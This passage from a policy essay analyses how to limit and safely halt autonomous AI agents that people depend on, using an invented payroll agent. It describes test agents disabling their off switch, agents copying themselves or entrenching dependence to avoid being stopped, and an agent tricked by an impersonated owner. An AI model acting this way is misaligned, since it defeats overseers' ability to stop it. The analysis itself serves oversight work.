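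The arrangement also works only if the company has money and somebody to run it. Andon Labs says it isn't running the shop as an economic opportunity, and a business with thousands of agents and thin margins might be less generous. If the hypothetical payroll agent's contracts belonged to a company whose only director was the missing owner, the company would still exist legally, but nobody could act for it. It would need a second director, or an agreement with another payroll provider to take over.

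### Building the limit into the objective

The limits so far restrict an agent from outside. Researchers have also tried to give agents an objective that discourages large side effects. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes the best-known of these, attainable utility preservation, for cases where people specified an agent's goal partly wrong. If the agent stays able to pursue many different goals, it will probably still be able to pursue the right one after someone corrects its goal.

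The designer gives the agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect towards auxiliary goal i, with later rewards counting for slightly less, if it took action a in situation s and then did its best. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅))

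The fraction measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The number λ sets how much weight this change gets.

For example, suppose the hypothetical payroll agent has two auxiliary goals, holding money and having access to computers, and could score 100 on each if it did nothing. Signing a clinic would raise these scores to 130 and 110. The total change is 40, or 0.2 of the original 200. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the penalty is 0.134. If the clinic's fee were worth 0.1, the agent would turn the clinic down.

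The penalty covers increases in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as decreases, because avoiding a shutdown increases that ability for almost any goal. A penalty for decreases alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. The full version of their agent passed all five tests and did not disable the off switch, while a version that penalised only decreases disabled it.

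A simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, also disabled the switch. The shutdown was due after two steps, so an agent that did nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, and disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. With the paper's default settings, the penalty for doing so was 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would have given 250. The full version avoided this mistake by looking nine steps ahead. Dependence builds up far more slowly. A payroll agent that signed up a clinic on day 90 might not gain protection until somebody proposed a halt on day 180, so the agent would have to look months ahead and predict how the host would react.

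Even with perfect foresight, the formula would register dependence only indirectly, because it measures what the agent can do, not what other people can do without it. Signing a clinic brings in money and may make a halt less likely, and the formula would penalize both. But if the clinic then dismissed the technician who ran its old system, the agent's abilities would hardly change, even though a halt would now leave patients much worse off. Adding an auxiliary goal such as "clinics can open their records without me" wouldn't help much. The agent could still achieve that goal by carrying out a handover, so its score would barely fall when it signed the clinic.

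The formula could even discourage a handover, since giving up customers and access reduces what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues wanted agents to accept shutdown without an incentive to shut themselves down. For a payroll agent, this means somebody else would have to start the handover.

Later work makes the approach more promising. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), showed that it scales to complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaced the agent's abilities with scores from separate overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. Its method raises λ after the agent does something undesirable and lowers it after safe actions. One overseer could score each action by how much it would add to the halting cost, which would measure other people's dependence directly. It should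 ignore actions that lower the cost, or the agent would again have a reason to avoid a handover. Overman and Bayati tested the method on coding problems and games, so nobody yet knows how well it would limit dependence in a real business. For now, an operator shouldn't rely on an agent's objective in place of a ceiling.

### Splitting the work

An operator could get around the ceiling by running more agents. In the invented case, six copies could share the work for the 200 firms, where the halting cost is $280,000. Four more could run the clinics' logins, with one agent for doctors and one for everyone else at each clinic. Each of the 10 agents would then cost $50,000 or less to stop, but stopping them all together would still cost $480,000. An agent could do this by itself if it can start copies, delegate work to subagents or persuade someone to register new companies.

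The limit on dependence should apply to the operator and include everything its agents and their subagents do. Otherwise the limit would depend on how someone divided the software into agents. Copies of one agent share its faults, and a host that loses trust in one will usually want to stop them all. If the owner is missing, the host can group agents that use the same bank account, credentials or instructions.

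Splitting customers among agents helps when it creates real alternatives. If 10 independent operators each served 20 of the firms, using different models and hosts, a host could stop one agent and the others could take over its customers. If the limit is counted by operator, each of the 10 has its own limit, but no operator can raise its limit by making copies of its agent.

The operator has a reason to undercount how many parties depend on its agent, and a missing operator can't count them at all, so other organisations have to enforce the limits, each with only some of the information. A host knows how many copies are running, though it may not know what contracts they have signed, and it could refuse to start another copy. A payment firm can see fees arriving from 200 customers and could refuse new payers during a freeze. A company registry can show that several companies have one owner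 and could require a human contact. Payment firms probably have the most leverage, because an agent can move to a careless host but still needs ordinary businesses to be able to pay it.

These checks would sometimes group unrelated agents or delay honest operators, though clear identities would help. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that firms should list all their agents, give each workload an identity and use it to limit access. Another security executive, Jason Rebholz, thinks a universal off switch is close to impossible and advises firms to control their own agents and keep others out. Limits on dependence could start the same way, with hosts and payment firms applying them to their own customers.

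American lawmakers have so far paid more attention to whether people can stop AI systems than to how much people depend on them. In July 2026, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button". A developer could meet such a requirement even if every clinic in a city relied on its systems for logins. The EU's rule that high-risk systems must be able to halt in a safe state comes closer to limiting dependence, although it does not define "safe".

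### What tight limits give up

Limits can keep useful services from people who want them. If the hypothetical agent saves each firm $20 a month compared with the next cheapest provider, a ceiling of $50,000 would reduce the number of firms it serves from 200 to 50, and the other 150 would together lose $36,000 a year in savings. These figures exclude the clinics, which the agent could not serve anyway under the rule on excluded roles. The ceiling would also lower the cost of a halt without notice by $230,000, but if the chance of such a halt is 10% a year, that reduction is worth an average of only $23,000 a year. The full benefit is larger because hosts would also hesitate less to stop harmful agents, but an operator could reasonably conclude that this ceiling is too tight.

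The operator may be able to keep the customers by making them easier to move. If all 200 firms were on monthly terms and could switch in one day, a halt would cost $40,000 and every firm would fit under the ceiling. This would require tested exports and another provider that had agreed to take all 200 at once. These arrangements would cost something, but perhaps much less than turning firms away. A remote clinic that has no other provider is harder to help. Letting the agent serve it under a person's supervision may be better than leaving it with nothing.

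A more fundamental objection is that trade with AI systems could make people safer. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that future AI systems with human-level abilities should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They expect such systems to have goals that conflict with ours. Under current law, an AI company may switch off or reprogram such a system at will, so the system has a reason to strike first, and people who expect that have a reason to strike before it does.

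Salib and Goldstein's model gives each side 1,000 points if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Contracts also let the two sides make small trades, each worth 3 points to both, and repeat them indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence about people, such as the finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today.

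The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth even 0.1% less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3,000, and attacking remains the better choice. Limits that made each trade less valuable would require still more patience, so someone who accepts the model has reason to worry about such limits.

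But the trades that keep the peace in this model are small, separate and repeated, more like monthly payroll than a two-year contract. Peace in the model also requires that both sides gain from trading, but not that either side find it difficult to leave. A firm that saves $20 a month by using the agent has a reason to keep it even if it could switch in a day. Shortening replacement times preserves that reason and removes only the disruption of a sudden halt. A ceiling that forces the agent to turn customers away does reduce trade, which is another reason to prefer limits that make switching easier. The systems in the model are also powerful enough to threaten humanity, which makes them very different from a payroll agent that its host can switch off.

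Salib and Goldstein want to attach duties to the rights they propose. These duties could bar AI systems from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. They also suggest basing penalties on how much a violation helps a system become ungovernable, since the violation may not have done any harm yet. The same approach would suit dependence. An agent that signs up a clinic without authority may harm nobody that day, but the penalty could reflect the $100,000 this adds to the cost of stopping the agent.

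They also consider whether granting rights early could become irreversible once AI systems were part of everyday life. They think it probably wouldn't, because people would unite against AI systems that had done something terrifying, such as trying to seize power. That may be true after a catastrophe, but OpenAI's users got GPT-4o back when no catastrophe had united people against it, and 200 firms told there is a 20% chance that something is wrong with their payroll will probably disagree about what to do until after payday.

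## Stopping an agent that others already depend on

The owner of the hypothetical payroll agent set none of these limits, so on day 180 its host has to stop software that 200 firms and two clinics already use. They need up to 20 more days of service, but someone else can provide it. The host can therefore plan how to shut down the agent separately from what happens to the wages and patient records.

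### The order of the steps

A host with time to prepare should do the following, in this order:

1. Freeze the agent's growth.
2. Copy its records and take over its credentials.
3. Check independently who depends on it.
4. Rank those dependants by how badly a halt could hurt them and how long they need to switch.
5. Notify them.
6. Move essential services to another operator.
7. Halt the agent on a fixed date that it can't extend.

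The freeze comes first because the other steps take time, and the agent could use that time to sign more customers. The cost of halting the invented agent has grown by an average of about $2,600 a day since day 0, so ten days without a freeze would add about $26,000. A third clinic alone would add $100,000. The host should revoke the credentials that let the agent sign or renew contracts and start copies of itself, and ask the payment firm to refuse fees from new customers, rather than rely on telling the agent to stop growing.

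The host then copies the wage records, contracts, clinic settings and list of queued payments to storage that the agent can't alter, and restores one copy to check that it works. Perez recommends offline copies of essential records because anything an agent can change or delete is still at risk after the agent stops. Once the copies work, a person takes over the administrator passwords. Changing the passwords first could be a mistake if the agent holds the only key to some encrypted files.

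The list of dependants should come from bank transfers and login records. The host should rank them by irreversible harm first and financial loss second. The clinics therefore come first, although the 160 firms on monthly terms would together lose almost as much. Work on the clinics' logins should also start first because it takes longest. The host should not delay the halt for a firm that needs a month to get its preferred report format elsewhere.

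A person should send the notice, since the agent could word it to provoke objections. The notice should give the date of the halt, the name of the new provider, instructions for getting records out and a number to call. Criminals may imitate the notice to collect firms' bank details, so it should include a way to check that it is real and should never ask for a password.

A dependant has switched to a replacement service only once it has used it. For a clinic, that means a doctor has opened a patient's records through the new system, and for a firm, it means employees have been paid through the new system. Firms that haven't switched when the agent is stopped could ask their banks to repeat last month's payments and correct them later. Some hourly workers would get the wrong amount, and someone who had left might get paid, but most employees would receive roughly what they were owed.

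The agent's remaining credentials should expire automatically on the chosen date. Only a named person should be able to extend them, and each extension should cover one service and end on a fixed date. Payments already under way may need to finish. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The host can likewise let a half-finished payroll run finish, as long as it trusts the payment list.

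Shutting something down can also remove a safeguard. Perez describes a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil that was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes powered by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A host that closes the payroll agent's account could similarly delete the only backups, or cut off a clinic that still signs in through that account. Before closing the account, the host should check what else depends on it.

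### Who can act when the owner is gone

Perez identifies six sites at which someone can interrupt a running agent. A halt at any one of them leaves something going.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What may continue after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer (whoever put the agent to work) | The program may retry or use another tool |
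| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud host | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, and requests already sent |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips already in use, which export controls don't reach |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

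In the invented case, the missing owner is the deployer, so nobody is managing the agent's connections to tools and services. But the organizations it connects to can still block it. The banks can refuse its payment orders, and the clinics can withdraw its access to their records.

The cloud host is probably best placed to lead the shutdown. It can copy the agent's storage, stop the server and prevent a restart on its own machines, although it can't stop a copy running with another host. The model provider can cut off the agent's account, but it may not know that the account belongs to a payroll service, and cutting it off halfway through a payday would leave some employees unpaid. The payment firm can block new fees and cap daily transfers, but it has no control over the clinics' logins.

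A court can order the firms that control the six sites to act. It may also be able to appoint a receiver, a person who takes charge of a business in the owner's place. The receiver would have clear authority to stop the agent and could negotiate with the dependants. Going to court is slow, because somebody has to bring a case and prove it. A regulator's powers depend on the country. Perez finds no AI-specific law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

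These parties also have to act in the right order, and they may have no duty to cooperate. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because anyone it tried to force would have left. Perez proposes that a plan made before the agent starts work should bind everyone whose help is needed to stop it. For the payroll agent, the plan might require the host to copy the records, the banks to cap payments and the model provider to wait until the last payday has cleared.

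The plan should also specify how to recognise a genuine stop order. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A competitor or thief could trick the payroll agent in the same way, and the clinics would lose their logins just as they would in a genuine stop.

### Halt at once or give ten days' notice

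An immediate halt on day 180 would cost dependants $480,000, while a halt with ten days' notice would cost them $140,000. Giving notice saves $340,000, so it is better unless the expected harm from the agent during those ten days exceeds that amount.

The expected harm is the probability that the agent is harmful times the damage a harmful agent could do in ten days. As before, suppose a harmful agent would eventually do $2 million of damage. If it could do half of that in ten days, the host should stop the agent at once when the host is more than 34% sure that the agent is harmful. If a cap on payments limits the damage to $200,000 over the ten days, giving notice is better even if the host is certain that the agent is harmful.

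| Choice | Total expected loss if the host is 20% sure | Total expected loss if the host is 40% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Halt at once | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Ten days' notice, $1 million of damage possible | $340,000 | $540,000 |
| Ten days' notice, $200,000 of damage possible | $180,000 | $220,000 |

A host that is 20% sure and considers only an immediate halt will leave the agent running. Giving notice makes the halt worthwhile, and capping payments makes it clearly worthwhile. But if all $2 million of damage could happen within the ten-day notice period, a halt after notice would come too late to prevent it.

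The host should keep extending the notice period as long as each extra day saves dependants more than the expected harm from leaving the agent running. For example, the first five days of notice might save dependants $50,000 each, the next ten $18,000 each, and the last five $10,000 each. If the host is 20% sure that the agent is harmful, and a harmful agent could do $100,000 of damage a day, each day of notice adds $20,000 of expected harm. The host should then stop the agent after five days, for a total expected loss of $330,000, including dependants' losses. If the damage is capped at $20,000 a day, each day adds only $4,000 of expected harm, so the host should give the full 20 days' notice, and the total falls to $80,000.

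The host can also stop each service on a different date. If it fears that wages are going to the wrong accounts, it can stop payments today, ask the firms' banks to repeat last month's payroll, and keep the logins running under a person's control. If it fears that the agent is altering drug doses, it should remove the agent's access to the clinics' records today, but it can give the firms notice before stopping their services. This works only if the agent has separate permissions for each service, because if a single password covers them all, the host can't stop one without stopping the rest.

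### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government order abruptly cut off many customers' access to two AI models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply.

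The halt hurt more people than the order covered. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access as well. The clinics would likewise lose access if the payroll host couldn't stop payments without also stopping logins.

Customers had almost no notice. *Grounded*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that by 9:59 p.m. requests to either model returned an error directing users to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 sessions already under way ended in an error. Anthropic advised developers who had built Fable 5 into their products to switch to another model.

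Most people could therefore carry on within minutes, with a weaker model. People in the middle of long tasks probably lost some work, and products that could call only Fable 5 stopped working until their developers changed them. If the invented payroll agent had run on Fable 5 with no fallback, its 200 firms would have found out about the order when wages failed to arrive, even though nobody had complained about the payroll service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) told companies to consider how deeply they had built such models into their tools and what they needed to do to keep operating.

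Perez reports that access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide relaunch on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), drawing on Reddit posts, says that Anthropic had promised subscribers two weeks of included access but gave them about ten days in total, with the last seven limited to half their weekly allowance. Some users complained about this, and also that Anthropic would redirect some programming tasks to Opus 4.8.

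Complaints about allowances suggest that ordinary subscribers lost little they needed. But this is weak evidence that abrupt halts are harmless, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to dismiss a payroll clerk or forget how to work without it. Its maker was also still operating and already had a substitute running. The defenders using Mythos 5 may have lost more, since they had been given it for abilities that Opus 4.8 was less likely to match. The payroll agent's customers have had up to six months to become dependent, and nobody has prepared a substitute.

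The way the halt ended is a more useful model. Access returned after Anthropic fixed a specific fault, just as the 737 MAX could fly again only after required changes to its software and pilot training. A host can set the same kind of condition before it stops an agent. If the payroll agent sent wages to the wrong accounts, it should return only after someone has found the cause and tested the repair, no matter how many firms ask for it back.

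### How the law weighs the cost of stopping

Some evidence supports lawmakers' focus on making AI systems easier to stop. Perez had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found that in about 80% of 1,213 incidents nothing stopped the system. But the database collects harms that AI systems helped cause, so it probably misses many cases in which switching a system off did the damage. It therefore can't show whether wrongly leaving systems running is more common than wrongly switching them off.

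A survey of forty laws, standards and company policies found only seven with binding requirements to stop anything. Three of the seven provide a way to stop a system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. That criterion might cover altered drug doses but not unpaid wages. None of the forty fully explains how several parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when the system may start again.

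Only two of the American proposals he examined address the harm a halt could do to other people. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, along with any modified versions under their control. Developers would have had to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and specify in advance the conditions for one. The bill didn't require anyone to provide a substitute to those who relied on a model, such as hospitals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

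The other proposal is a bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu announced it on 23 July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The office cited the Fable 5 episode as one reason for the bill, complaining that the government "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The missing payroll owner's business is far too small to qualify, but the company that provides its model might.

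Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would write rules on what these companies must be able to shut down. The Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to also require milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving those operations is the closest any of these proposals comes to a handover, but the Secretary could decide not to require it.

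The bill gives dependants less protection in an emergency. Once a serious incident has happened, the Secretary could order action in proportion to the incident, and the text doesn't say that the harm from stopping the system counts. The company would have to tell users as soon as practicable, which could be after they had lost the service. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill gives no such right to a clinic that relied on the system. However, an order could suspend a single account, which would stop one payroll agent without affecting everyone else who uses the same model.

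Neither this bill nor any other federal law on stopping AI had passed by 4 October 2026, when Perez completed his survey. Officials have issued advice, and Gulf News reports that Newsom signed an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work. The order only requests proposals, so it gives a host no new power.

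In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on controlling agents. According to Gulf News, the guidance says that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also have to restrict its network access and cut its links to the infrastructure running its model. It also recommends giving an agent access only to what its task requires. This is sensible advice, but a clinic may need those same network links to open its records. An operator following the guidance should find out before an emergency which links the clinics need.

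Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to the people they serve to keep a minimum service running when an AI system stops. They would have to be able to decide which patients need urgent care, authorise payments or keep water flowing, but wouldn't have to restore normal service. Separate rules would set the minimum for each sector. He finds that existing American rules on emergency planning don't require these institutions to be able to work without AI.

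In the invented case, each clinic might meet this duty with a daily read-only copy of allergies, prescriptions and appointments. If this cut each clinic's loss from $5,000 to $1,000 a day, the cost of halting the agent without notice would fall from $480,000 to $320,000, and the probability of harm needed to justify an immediate halt would fall from 24% to 16%. Small clinics could fairly object to the expense, but the copy would make patients safer, including when the agent failed by itself, and would not protect the agent from being stopped.

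Perez would also let an agency order cloud hosts, model providers and similar firms to interrupt an agent when serious harm is imminent. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, limit the disruption to others and expire soon unless the agency showed that it was still necessary. A specific order may also be more likely to survive in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second ban to the same effect. By the time the second ban ended, rigs had left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

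### The precedent that each halt sets

If hosts spare one agent because people depend on it, operators learn that they can protect the next one by getting people to depend on it too. If hosts again stop 10% of easy-to-stop agents each month and 2% of hard-to-stop ones, an easy agent will last ten months on average and a hard one 50. If the invented payroll agent earns $20,000 a month in fees, taking on the clinics could add up to 40 months of fees, or $800,000 before costs. The owner would therefore have a reason to run the clinics' logins for free. An agent pursuing revenue could reach the same conclusion without him.

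Bank rescues create a similar problem. If lenders expect the government to save a large bank, they have less reason to care how it uses their money. The bank can then borrow cheaply and take bigger risks, and other banks have a reason to grow until the government would save them too.

A host can protect those who depend on an agent without protecting the agent. It could publish a rule that essential services will continue under another operator for as long as people need to switch, and that the agent will stop on a fixed date however many people rely on it. Any fees collected during the handover would help pay for it. Taking on a clinic would earn the agent fees until the stop date but wouldn't postpone that date.

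Governments sometimes treat failed banks this way. When American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, they announced within days that every depositor would get all their money back. They didn't protect the shareholders, and they removed the senior managers. A successor bank could give depositors their money, so protecting them didn't require saving the old bank.

But such a rule deters nobody unless people expect the host to follow it. Suppose the payroll host threatens to halt the agent immediately whenever it is 20% sure of harm. On day 180, halting would cost dependants more than the expected harm it prevented, so an owner could reasonably guess that the host would back down. If another operator could take over everything within a day, the halt would cost only $50,000, and the host would want to carry out its threat whenever it was more than 2.5% sure of harm. The rule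 is believable mostly because of the standby operator, with tested copies of the records and money set aside to pay for the work, and a stern announcement adds little to that.

It also helps if the person who decides earns nothing from the agent and the host has followed the rule before. OpenAI gave users reason to think that protest worked when it brought back GPT-4o in August 2025, but it gave them reason to doubt this by retiring the model in February 2026 despite further protests.

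Fully protecting the people and firms that depend on an agent gives them less reason to choose one carefully. Insurance on American bank deposits normally stops at $250,000 per depositor, so people with larger deposits have a reason to watch their bank. In 2023 regulators went beyond that limit under pressure, and a company hosting a payroll agent might do the same for its customers. A better rule would protect wages and patient care in full but leave firms to bear the loss of a cheap contract, especially if they signed it knowing that the agent's owner had vanished.

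A fixed shutdown date is least believable when only the agent can provide an essential service. If no one else could run a remote clinic's logins, for example, everyone would know that the host wouldn't switch the agent off on that date. The host should then promise something it would do, such as putting the agent under a person's control, keeping the growth freeze in place and using the agent's fees to pay for a replacement. The agent would still gain some time by being irreplaceable, but it couldn't use that time to add customers.
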